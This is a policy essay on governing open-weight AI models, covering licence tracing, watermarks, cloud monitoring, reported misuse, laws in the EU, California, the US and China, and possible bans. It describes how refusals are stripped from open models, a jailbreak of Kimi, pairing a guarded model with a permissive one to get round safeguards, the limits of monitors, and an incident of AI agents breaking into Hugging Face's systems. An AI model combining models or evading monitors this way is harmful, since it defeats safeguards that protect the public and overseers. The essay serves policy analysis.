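A site that hosts weights can record who downloads them. The model described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), for example, has a gated download on Hugging Face that records each person's agreement to an acceptable-use policy. Such a record could help an investigator who already has a suspect, but it doesn't show what the person did with the model, and it doesn't cover people who get a copy from someone else. Apertus has an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone pass the weights on. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that this licence legally rules out limits on later use.

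Other licences restrict use. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a family of "responsible AI" licences whose restrictions are generally meant to pass to altered versions of a model. To find out whether they do, Xu, Ye and colleagues analysed 2.14 million model pages on Hugging Face in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (2026). They traced the descendants of 1,916 models that carried ethical restrictions. A descendant might be a retrained version, a compressed copy or a merger of several models.

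The share of descendants that visibly carried the restrictions halved with every 1.31 steps from the original. On that curve, about 59% still show them after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. Xu and colleagues also found that, at seven steps, an outsider could tell from the public record which restrictions applied for only 9% of models. The main reason is that people who alter a model have to restate the restrictions by hand, and many leave the licence field empty. Restrictions disappear even faster when people build applications. According to *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), AI-specific licences that forbid certain uses survived only 4.2% of the steps from a model to an application.

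These figures describe labels, which a person planning an attack will ignore. Lost labels matter more to a company that wants to obey the rules and to a site deciding which models to remove. Xu and colleagues find that requiring people to declare a licence would help more than automatically copying the parent model's licence, because some families of models have no licence to copy. Hugging Face could impose this requirement on its site. However, thousands of models without refusals are openly named as such, so missing labels don't explain why these models remain available.

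*International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes technical ways to trace models that don't depend on anyone filling in a form. They include watermarks, hidden patterns in a model's weights or output, and methods for working out whether one model is an altered version of another. These could help an investigator who finds a model on a criminal's computer, or a site that wants to recognise copies of a model it has removed. But people can remove, forge or damage many of these marks with fairly simple changes.

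A watermark in text or code is also less useful when models are misused in combination, because it identifies only the model that wrote the final version. That may be the permissive open model, even if a guarded closed model solved the hard part. An investigator could then wrongly conclude that the open model was capable of the hard part, and the closed model's provider might never learn that its model was involved.

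Bengio and colleagues warn that broad tracking of models could also expose legitimate research to surveillance. It is less intrusive for an open developer to monitor what people publish about its model. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) suggest watching research papers, code-sharing sites and social media for new ways to make existing models more capable, and retesting the models when one appears. Outsiders also report problems directly to developers. According to CBS News, the security company Mindgard got Moonshot's open-weight Kimi 2.6 to ignore its safeguards within a week. Mindgard said it had told Moonshot and received no reply. A developer that gets such a report should at least warn users and fix the next version.

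### What a cloud firm could notice

Many users of large open-weight models rent computers to run them. Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, consider three things a cloud firm could check.

A firm that rents out computing power could check who its customers are, as a bank does, though critics consider this incompatible with privacy rules. The firm could also have an automated system inspect a small part of its customers' activity and keep records only when it detects a particular kind of misuse with high confidence. This is easier when the firm runs the model for the customer. When the customer rents bare machines, the firm might need new methods for examining data without exposing it. The firm could also look for unusual patterns in computing load, such as a sudden burst of the kind of work needed to search a lot of code for flaws.

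The computing load alone would probably reveal little. Anthropic's browser attack with GLM-5.3-Flash cost only about $20, and a job that small would hardly stand out on a commercial cloud. An attacker who sends the hard part of the task to a guarded model needs even less computing power for the permissive one. Load monitoring is better suited to detecting large operations, such as retraining a big model or running thousands of attempts at once, but many legitimate companies do those things too.

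Goemans and colleagues think the checks are more promising together. A suspicious sample of content and a spike in load might justify a closer look, unless the firm has verified that the customer does that kind of work. They add that nobody has yet studied in depth whether cloud monitoring is commercially, technically and legally feasible. At best, it would cover rented machines and miss small models that people run on home computers.

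### Reported misuse

Bengio and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This is the most settled finding about open weights. The images themselves are evidence of the harm, so no developer or cloud firm has to catch anyone making them to establish it.

In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike reported on attacks in 14 countries that were made with a DeepSeek model. Security firms can find such attacks by investigating the victims' systems, regardless of who ran the model. But the number of countries does not show whether the attackers also used a second model, or what they could have done without DeepSeek's.

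Closed providers can see more of how their models are used than open-weight developers can, which is how Anthropic could find the biology-related misuse of Claude. The same people may also have used other models. A company can report that a customer asked about part of a task, but it usually can't tell where the customer got help with the rest.

Even a single model's records can be hard to interpret before any harm occurs. Brown and colleagues cite the person who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. The attack caused one death and seven injuries. He had asked ChatGPT several factual questions, including whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Thousands of other people must ask such questions for ordinary reasons. The case shows that a dangerous person can ask harmless-looking questions, but it is weak evidence that a monitor could have identified him beforehand.

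Isak and Dressman cite three reports on campaigns to produce malicious software, from OpenAI, Anthropic and the security firm Gambit, whose report covers a breach of Mexican government systems. They write that the attackers used several accounts, sessions "and/or model types". This could include one person with two accounts on the same service, a case that a single provider can handle by linking the accounts. The phrase doesn't show how many of the attackers used more than one model, or whether those who did gained anything from it.

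Companies could make their reports more useful by stating what evidence they have of a second model, which parts of the task their own model did, and which it refused. If the guarded model solved the hard parts and refused the rest, and the attack still went ahead, that would be much stronger evidence of combined use than the attacker also having a DeepSeek account. Companies should also say how many accounts they examined. Without that number, readers can't tell whether a rise in reported cases reflects more misuse or just more searching.

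### Monitoring instead of restricting

In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence on the risks and act if the evidence justified it, possibly by restricting them. This was a reasonable position when open-weight models were weaker and there was little evidence either way.

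President Trump revoked the executive order behind the report in January 2025, but some of the work continued. NIST, the US standards agency, published a report on monitoring deployed AI systems, AI 800-4, in March 2026, and its testing centre CAISI has assessed open-weight models, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. These assessments provide the evidence on capabilities that NTIA wanted, but they don't show what people do with the models after downloading them. No observer in the first table can supply much of that information.

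The advice also depends on evidence arriving while the government can still act. Once a model's weights are public, evidence can only influence later releases. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that the EU's code of practice acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, and instead encourages developers to focus on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to users.

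A government that prefers monitoring to restriction could decide in advance which findings would change its policy, such as a confirmed attack in which an open-weight model supplied something the attackers could not have got elsewhere. Otherwise it may take a lack of reports as a sign of safety. Because so much of the use goes unobserved, a year without reported misuse is only weak evidence that a release was harmless.

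## What governments can require of open releases

A developer's threshold binds only that developer, and a company without one can release any model unless a government stops it. The European Union and California have laws that cover open-weight models, the US government runs a voluntary review, and China has drafted export controls. None of these appears to require a developer to test its model together with other companies' models, but some of their wording could apply to harm that two models cause together.

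| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Which models | Treatment of open weights | Reach into combined misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Main duties presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Lighter duties below that level, equal duties above it | Possible, through the Code of Practice |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Above 10²⁶ operations | Same as closed models | Yes, if the model contributed materially |
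| US voluntary review | Operating | "Covered frontier models" | Apparently excluded | Guarded partner only |
| China's export catalogue | Draft, with registration already required | 10²⁶ operations, 2 trillion weights or a top-ten ranking | Licence, possibly automatic | Only by keeping a partner from being published |
| China's safety framework 3.0 | Guidance | All | Warnings about removed safeguards | Little |

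### The European exemption and where it ends

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who provides a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that publishes the weights and a description of the architecture under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two requirements. The exemption matters little for misuse, since none of the four requires a provider to prevent it.

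The EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models ends when a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model because of its capabilities or reach, and a provider can argue that a larger one poses no such risk. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The strongest Chinese open-weight models can therefore be above the European threshold and still far below California's. Llama 2 70B was one of the two models in the clearest pair from the 2024 experiments, yet its training used about 8 × 10²³ operations, roughly a twelfth of the European threshold.

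Above the threshold, open and closed developers have the same duties. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Code of Practice, which developers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply, adds detail. Signatories commit to using safeguards that withstand retraining, taking into account how they release the model, and to testing the model with as much skill as realistic attackers would have. For an open-weight model, this comes close to requiring a worst-case test. An appendix also lists interactions with other AI models among the possible sources of systemic risk. A regulator could use this to ask a developer which other models it had considered, but the developer could probably satisfy the Code without testing its model in combination with any other.

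Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that retrains someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. O'Brien and colleagues' simulated attack on filtered models used about 1.2 × 10¹⁹, some 280,000 times less. Someone who removes a model's refusals will therefore almost never become a provider. The original developer has to consider such changes before release if its model is above the 10²⁵ threshold, but nobody has a provider's duties for the altered copy.

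Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but such an order would not reach copies of open weights that people already have. *Beyond the Binary* calls current frameworks unequipped for open weights because of gaps like this one.

Compensation for victims comes under a different law, the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, people harmed by a defective product need not prove negligence. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. That exemption may protect a university, but it is less clear that it protects a company that gives away weights to attract customers. A manufacturer remains fully liable to the victim even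 when a third party helped cause the damage. This rule seems to suit combined misuse, but the victim must still show a defect, and it would be hard to call a guarded model defective for answering a harmless question.

### How California treats harm from several programs

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines deployment to include making a model available for copying or modification, so publishing weights brings the same duties as opening a service. Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a framework for catastrophic risk and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives the state no power to block a release and creates no right for victims of an attack to sue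 for damages.

The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition excludes harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm".

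This exclusion excuses only a model that did not contribute materially to the harm. Another AI model is presumably "other software", so harm from a pair still counts for each frontier model that contributed materially. The 2024 results suggest how the test might work, although those models were too small for the law to cover and the harm was only simulated. Claude 3 Opus raised the rate at which Llama 2 70B produced code that worked but was flawed from 3.3% to 42.7%, and few people would call that immaterial. In the persuasion experiment with one reader, Opus added fewer than four points to what Mistral 7B achieved alone, so Opus's developer would have a much better defence.

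The rest of the definition leaves gaps. If a guarded model writes ordinary-looking code and a permissive model then carries out the cyberattack, the guarded model arguably has not engaged in a cyberattack, so its developer could say that the risk falls outside the definition, however much the code helped. The weapons clause is broader, because expert-level assistance could include answers that looked harmless. A permissive model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations is not a frontier model, so its developer has no duties under the law.

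Another exclusion affects how developers calculate marginal risk. The law disregards information that people can already get in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook but not a rival's open-weight model, so it can't use another company's careless release to justify its own, at least for information.

### The federal review and its exclusion

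The federal government relies mainly on cooperation. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary process for companies to work with the government before they deploy frontier models, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationalities at short notice, so it switched both models off worldwide. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply, and describes the pre-deployment review as voluntary but backed by the threat of export controls.

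MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that little is known about the review but that it apparently excludes open-weight models, whether Chinese or American. He attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology companies. When someone misuses a guarded model and a permissive open-weight model together, the government may therefore have reviewed only the guarded one before release.

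Later federal measures dealt mostly with Chinese companies. In October, the government made public an order banning DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies. On 15 November, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop companies based in China and some other countries from using advanced American chips through data centres elsewhere. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule takes effect only when it is published in the Federal Register, which had not happened by 18 November. The rule could slow the training of later models, but it does not affect weights that are already public.

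The same rule formally ended an older one that would have controlled some weights directly. The older rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, restricted exports of closed weights trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains that this rule exempted published weights, as well as any closed model less powerful than the strongest published one. Each stronger open release would therefore have loosened the controls on closed models. The EU's Code similarly exempts a closed model from its security measures if some open-weight model is more capable. This makes sense if people only use one model in place of another, but a closed model that is weaker overall may still have abilities that open-weight models lack, and someone who obtained its weights could combine it with them.

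### China's draft and its guidance

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control catalogue. For large language models, ChinaTalk explains, the draft would require a licence to export weights, source code and other core technology if a model meets any one of three tests:

- at least 10²⁶ training operations
- at least 2 trillion weights
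- a place in the global top ten for performance, usage, safety or some other measure

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) mentions a further condition, that the developer trained the model on "important data", meaning information whose leak could endanger national security or public safety. If that condition applies broadly, the draft may cover far fewer models than the three tests alone would.

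No released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October. Four had reached the second, including Kimi K3. GLM-5.3, with about 750 billion weights, is below both, even though American government testers considered it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The draft could still cover it if it ranked in the top ten, but the ministries do not name a ranking body, and rankings often disagree. Ding and Anderson report that the draft also bans outright the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. It is unclear whether the ban would cover a general model that happens to be good at hacking.

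Much also depends on how officials treat publication. The commerce ministry has said that technology already in the public domain is exempt and that exports involving open-source AI can go through simpler procedures, such as automatic licences. An automatic licence would stop very little. The exemption also gives developers a reason to publish before the rule is final. Until then, exporters have to register on a form with a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. The draft's comment period was due to end in mid-November.

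*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published in September by TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, warns that people can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that nobody can update every copy. It also criticises closed models because their safety rules are hard for outsiders to check. 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) reports that the framework sets out what people are prohibited from doing when they download and use open models. It is not binding, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar in Beijing, told the outlet that regulators can use it to judge companies. The framework's warning about open models covers a single model with its safeguards removed, not what that model could do with another.

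China has had reasons to tolerate open releases. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, lists goodwill abroad, investor attention, and a chip shortage that makes it hard for Chinese companies to serve all their users themselves. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change the government's mind, since it already controls the domestic internet closely, but thinks that cyber threats to Chinese interests might. The October draft fits his guess, since the ministry justified it by the risk that non-state or malicious actors could use AI to attack critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems.

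### What defenders would lose

The best example of the defenders' case is Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the company finished the investigation with GLM-5.2 on its own servers after closed models' safeguards blocked its requests for help. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) makes the milder claim that the restricted American models were less useful for the work.

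An investigator has to show the model malicious code and ask what it does, and so does an attacker who wants to improve that code. A service that cannot distinguish between them may refuse both. Running a model locally also keeps the evidence, which can include customers' data and passwords, off another company's machines. When guarded models refused its requests, Hugging Face took them to a model that would answer, using for defence the same method that attackers use in combined misuse.

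Nvidia's July industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, concedes that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers, that many teams can find and fix flaws in open models, and that closed models can be breached and so are not inherently safe. More than 230 other technology companies and organisations have backed the letter, according to Lawfare.

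Two further arguments concern what a restriction would achieve. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* points out that building a biological or chemical weapon also takes materials, equipment, laboratory access and practical skill, so governments can intervene at those points. It adds that closed models can give much of the same written help, and that foreign open models will remain available whatever the United States does. An article in Just Security argues that most governments, universities and start-ups cannot build a frontier model or rely entirely on expensive closed ones, so they would build on Chinese open models if American ones disappeared.

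The shutdown of Anthropic's models in June strengthens this argument. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* recounts that customers lost Fable 5 for almost three weeks because of an unpublished letter. A ministry outside the United States that runs open weights on its own machines does not face that risk.

The Hugging Face case is strong evidence that some defenders need a model that will not refuse them, but weaker evidence that developers must publish their most capable models, because GLM-5.2 was months behind the frontier and was still good enough. Closed developers could also approve defenders in advance and give them a model with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic does with Mythos Preview. But a company under attack can't wait for approval, and a small one may not know it needs approval until the attack starts. Keeping existing open models legal would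 meet much of this need without deciding whether developers should release stronger ones.

### Proposals short of a general ban

Few of the main participants want to prohibit open weights altogether. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that on 27 July, three days after the letter, Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips and distillation, but did not support a blanket ban. He treats open weights differently because developers cannot revoke access or update safeguards after release. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and other critics see a danger of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competition, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Anthropic would benefit commercially from limits on open rivals, so its proposals need careful examination, but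 its point about revoking access is correct.

Controls on distillation matter for combined misuse because they would limit how much people can improve a permissive model by training it on a guarded model's outputs. They would work best against large operations with thousands of accounts, since small-scale training of the kind Kaunismaa and colleagues studied would be much harder to spot.

MacCarthy wants the government to review open and closed models equally. He points to Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got into an outside company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and he sees no reason to exempt that version from the same tests. The usual objection is that testing an open model with safeguards is pointless, because attackers will remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, through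 distillation and retraining. That understates the difference, since the provider of a closed model can close the account of a customer who retrains it. A better reply is that reviewers can test the worst case by removing the safeguards themselves. This kind of review would be more useful for open models than for closed ones, because it is the last chance to act before the weights are published.

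The Manhattan Institute proposes giving American developers the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. In return, the developers would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. These models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and unlikely to reveal valuable secrets. The institute admits that the range of models meeting all three conditions is narrow.

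A developer required to publish on a schedule may have trouble stopping a release when a test goes badly. If developers could legally cooperate, they could also test their models in combination with a rival's service without risking their accounts, and share confirmed cases of misuse. The independent evaluators would need instructions to test such combinations.

On 20 November, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House's select committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. The seven-month investigation drew on documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the developer of Cursor, a coding tool built partly on a Chinese model. The committees found that Chinese open-weight models are widely used because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models, and that the United States has no competitive alternative at the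 same price.

The committees also warn that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. They cite a September report by an American developer that Z.ai's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which had appeared five months earlier. That capability is serious, but a five-month gap is barely shorter than a six-month one. The committees also estimate that removing the Z.ai model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing power.

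The report's 12 recommendations include banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and barring the use of federal cybersecurity grants to pay for them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. These measures might protect American organisations from hidden behaviour in models they use themselves, but they would not stop an attacker from using the same models against those organisations.

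Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports another recommendation for a national open-weight initiative with public computing power, shared evaluation facilities, and lawful access to American frontier models for training. Developers could use that access to deliberately transfer ability from closed models to open ones. If this succeeded, American open-weight models would compete better with Chinese ones, but attackers would also have stronger permissive models to combine with others once someone removed the refusals. The shared evaluation facilities would be a natural place to measure that risk before each release.

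### Where a ban can take effect

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask how a ban would work in practice, whether a government could implement it, and what it would mean for countries that want control over their own technology. The answers depend on the point of control.

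| Point of control | Whom a government can order | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Before publication | Developers in its territory | Developers elsewhere |
| Sites that share weights | Sites under its jurisdiction | Private copies and sites abroad |
| Cloud firms | Firms that rent out computers or run models | Models on private machines |
| Chips | Exporters, and data centres that depend on them | Weights that already exist |
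| Guarded models | Closed developers in its territory | Services run from other countries |

A government has by far the most control before the weights are published, because one company may hold the only copies. It can still require tests, ask for changes or forbid the release. The June order against Anthropic showed how quickly a government can use such power over a closed model. The order's legal basis is new, however. According to Mondaq, the Commerce Department had never before treated access to a model as an export.

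After a model's weights are published, a government has to rely on intermediaries to restrict access to them. MacCarthy argues that a ban could reach sites like Hugging Face and cloud firms like Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and would make dangerous models unattractive to ordinary users. MacCarthy is right about ordinary users but too optimistic about determined attackers, who may already have a copy or may run a small model at home. If a ban had led to the deletion of 99.9% of the 441,348 copies of GLM-5.3-Flash downloaded by 2 September, about 440 would have remained, and anyone with one of them could have started sharing the model again.

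A ban on hosting could still keep the largest models from many attackers, who could not afford the machines needed to run them without commercial clouds. But it would also push some users towards smaller models that leave fewer traces, and it would hinder defenders. Hugging Face, for example, could not openly have used a banned GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack on its own systems.

American officials have considered several such measures. Lawfare mentions proposals to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions were "on the table". Another article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would end open access, because developers would have to check every recipient's identity, and would do little about domestic misuse. It favors judging each model separately. This seems sensible, since a general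 rule would cover many models that don't raise the best misuse rate, and a compute threshold could miss small models that do.

### Why one country cannot remove a partner

The flawed-code experiment happens to involve two countries: Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus are American, and Mistral 7B is French. The table shows the highest success rate that a person with access to these models could have reached if one or both countries had stopped the open releases. (It leaves out every other model.)

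| Weights withheld | Best remaining option | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mistral 7B with Opus | 49.7% |
| Llama 2 70B, by the United States | Mistral 7B with Opus | 49.7% |
| Mistral 7B, by France | Llama 2 70B with Opus | 42.7% |
| Both | Opus alone | 0.0% |

In this small example, the American restriction alone would have prevented no misuse, the French one alone would have prevented little, and the two together would have prevented all of it. With dozens of publishers instead of two, a single country that stayed out of the agreement could undo most of its effect. A government acting alone could also regulate the guarded partner. If the United States had made Opus unavailable, the highest success rate would have fallen to the 24.3% that Mistral 7B achieved alone, but honest customers would have lost Opus too. Requiring closed developers to monitor accounts would be far less disruptive,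 and it would make some combined misuse harder regardless of what other countries published.

In late 2026, the strongest guarded model is American and the strongest open-weight model is Chinese, so a person who combines them uses one model that Washington can regulate and another that only Beijing could have stopped before publication. Each government has also warned about the other country's models. In September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, according to The Standard. The House committees warn about Chinese open-weight models in similar terms.

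The United States and China already cooperate against online scams and networks that share child sexual abuse material. MacCarthy thinks they could extend this cooperation to AI if they focused on narrow technical problems such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. He also argues that the United States weakened its position by leaving open models out of its review. If every model had to pass the same tests before entering the American market, Chinese developers would have a reason to take them. This requirement would give the United States some influence over companies that want American customers, but little over a developer content to publish weights for free from abroad.

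After the September summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, according to Axios and Reuters. Such a channel could help when an attack uses models from both countries, since investigators on each side could supply part of the record. But it would help only after something has gone wrong, when the weights may already be public.

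Testing before release would require a different kind of cooperation, because a Chinese developer has the unpublished weights and American institutes have special access to the guarded models. The two sides could agree on a set of tasks, let the models exchange requests through a controlled connection, and share only the success rates, so neither would have to give its model to the other. Each government would still have to trust the other's testers with results that reveal how well its own companies' models can carry out attacks, which may be the hardest part to negotiate.
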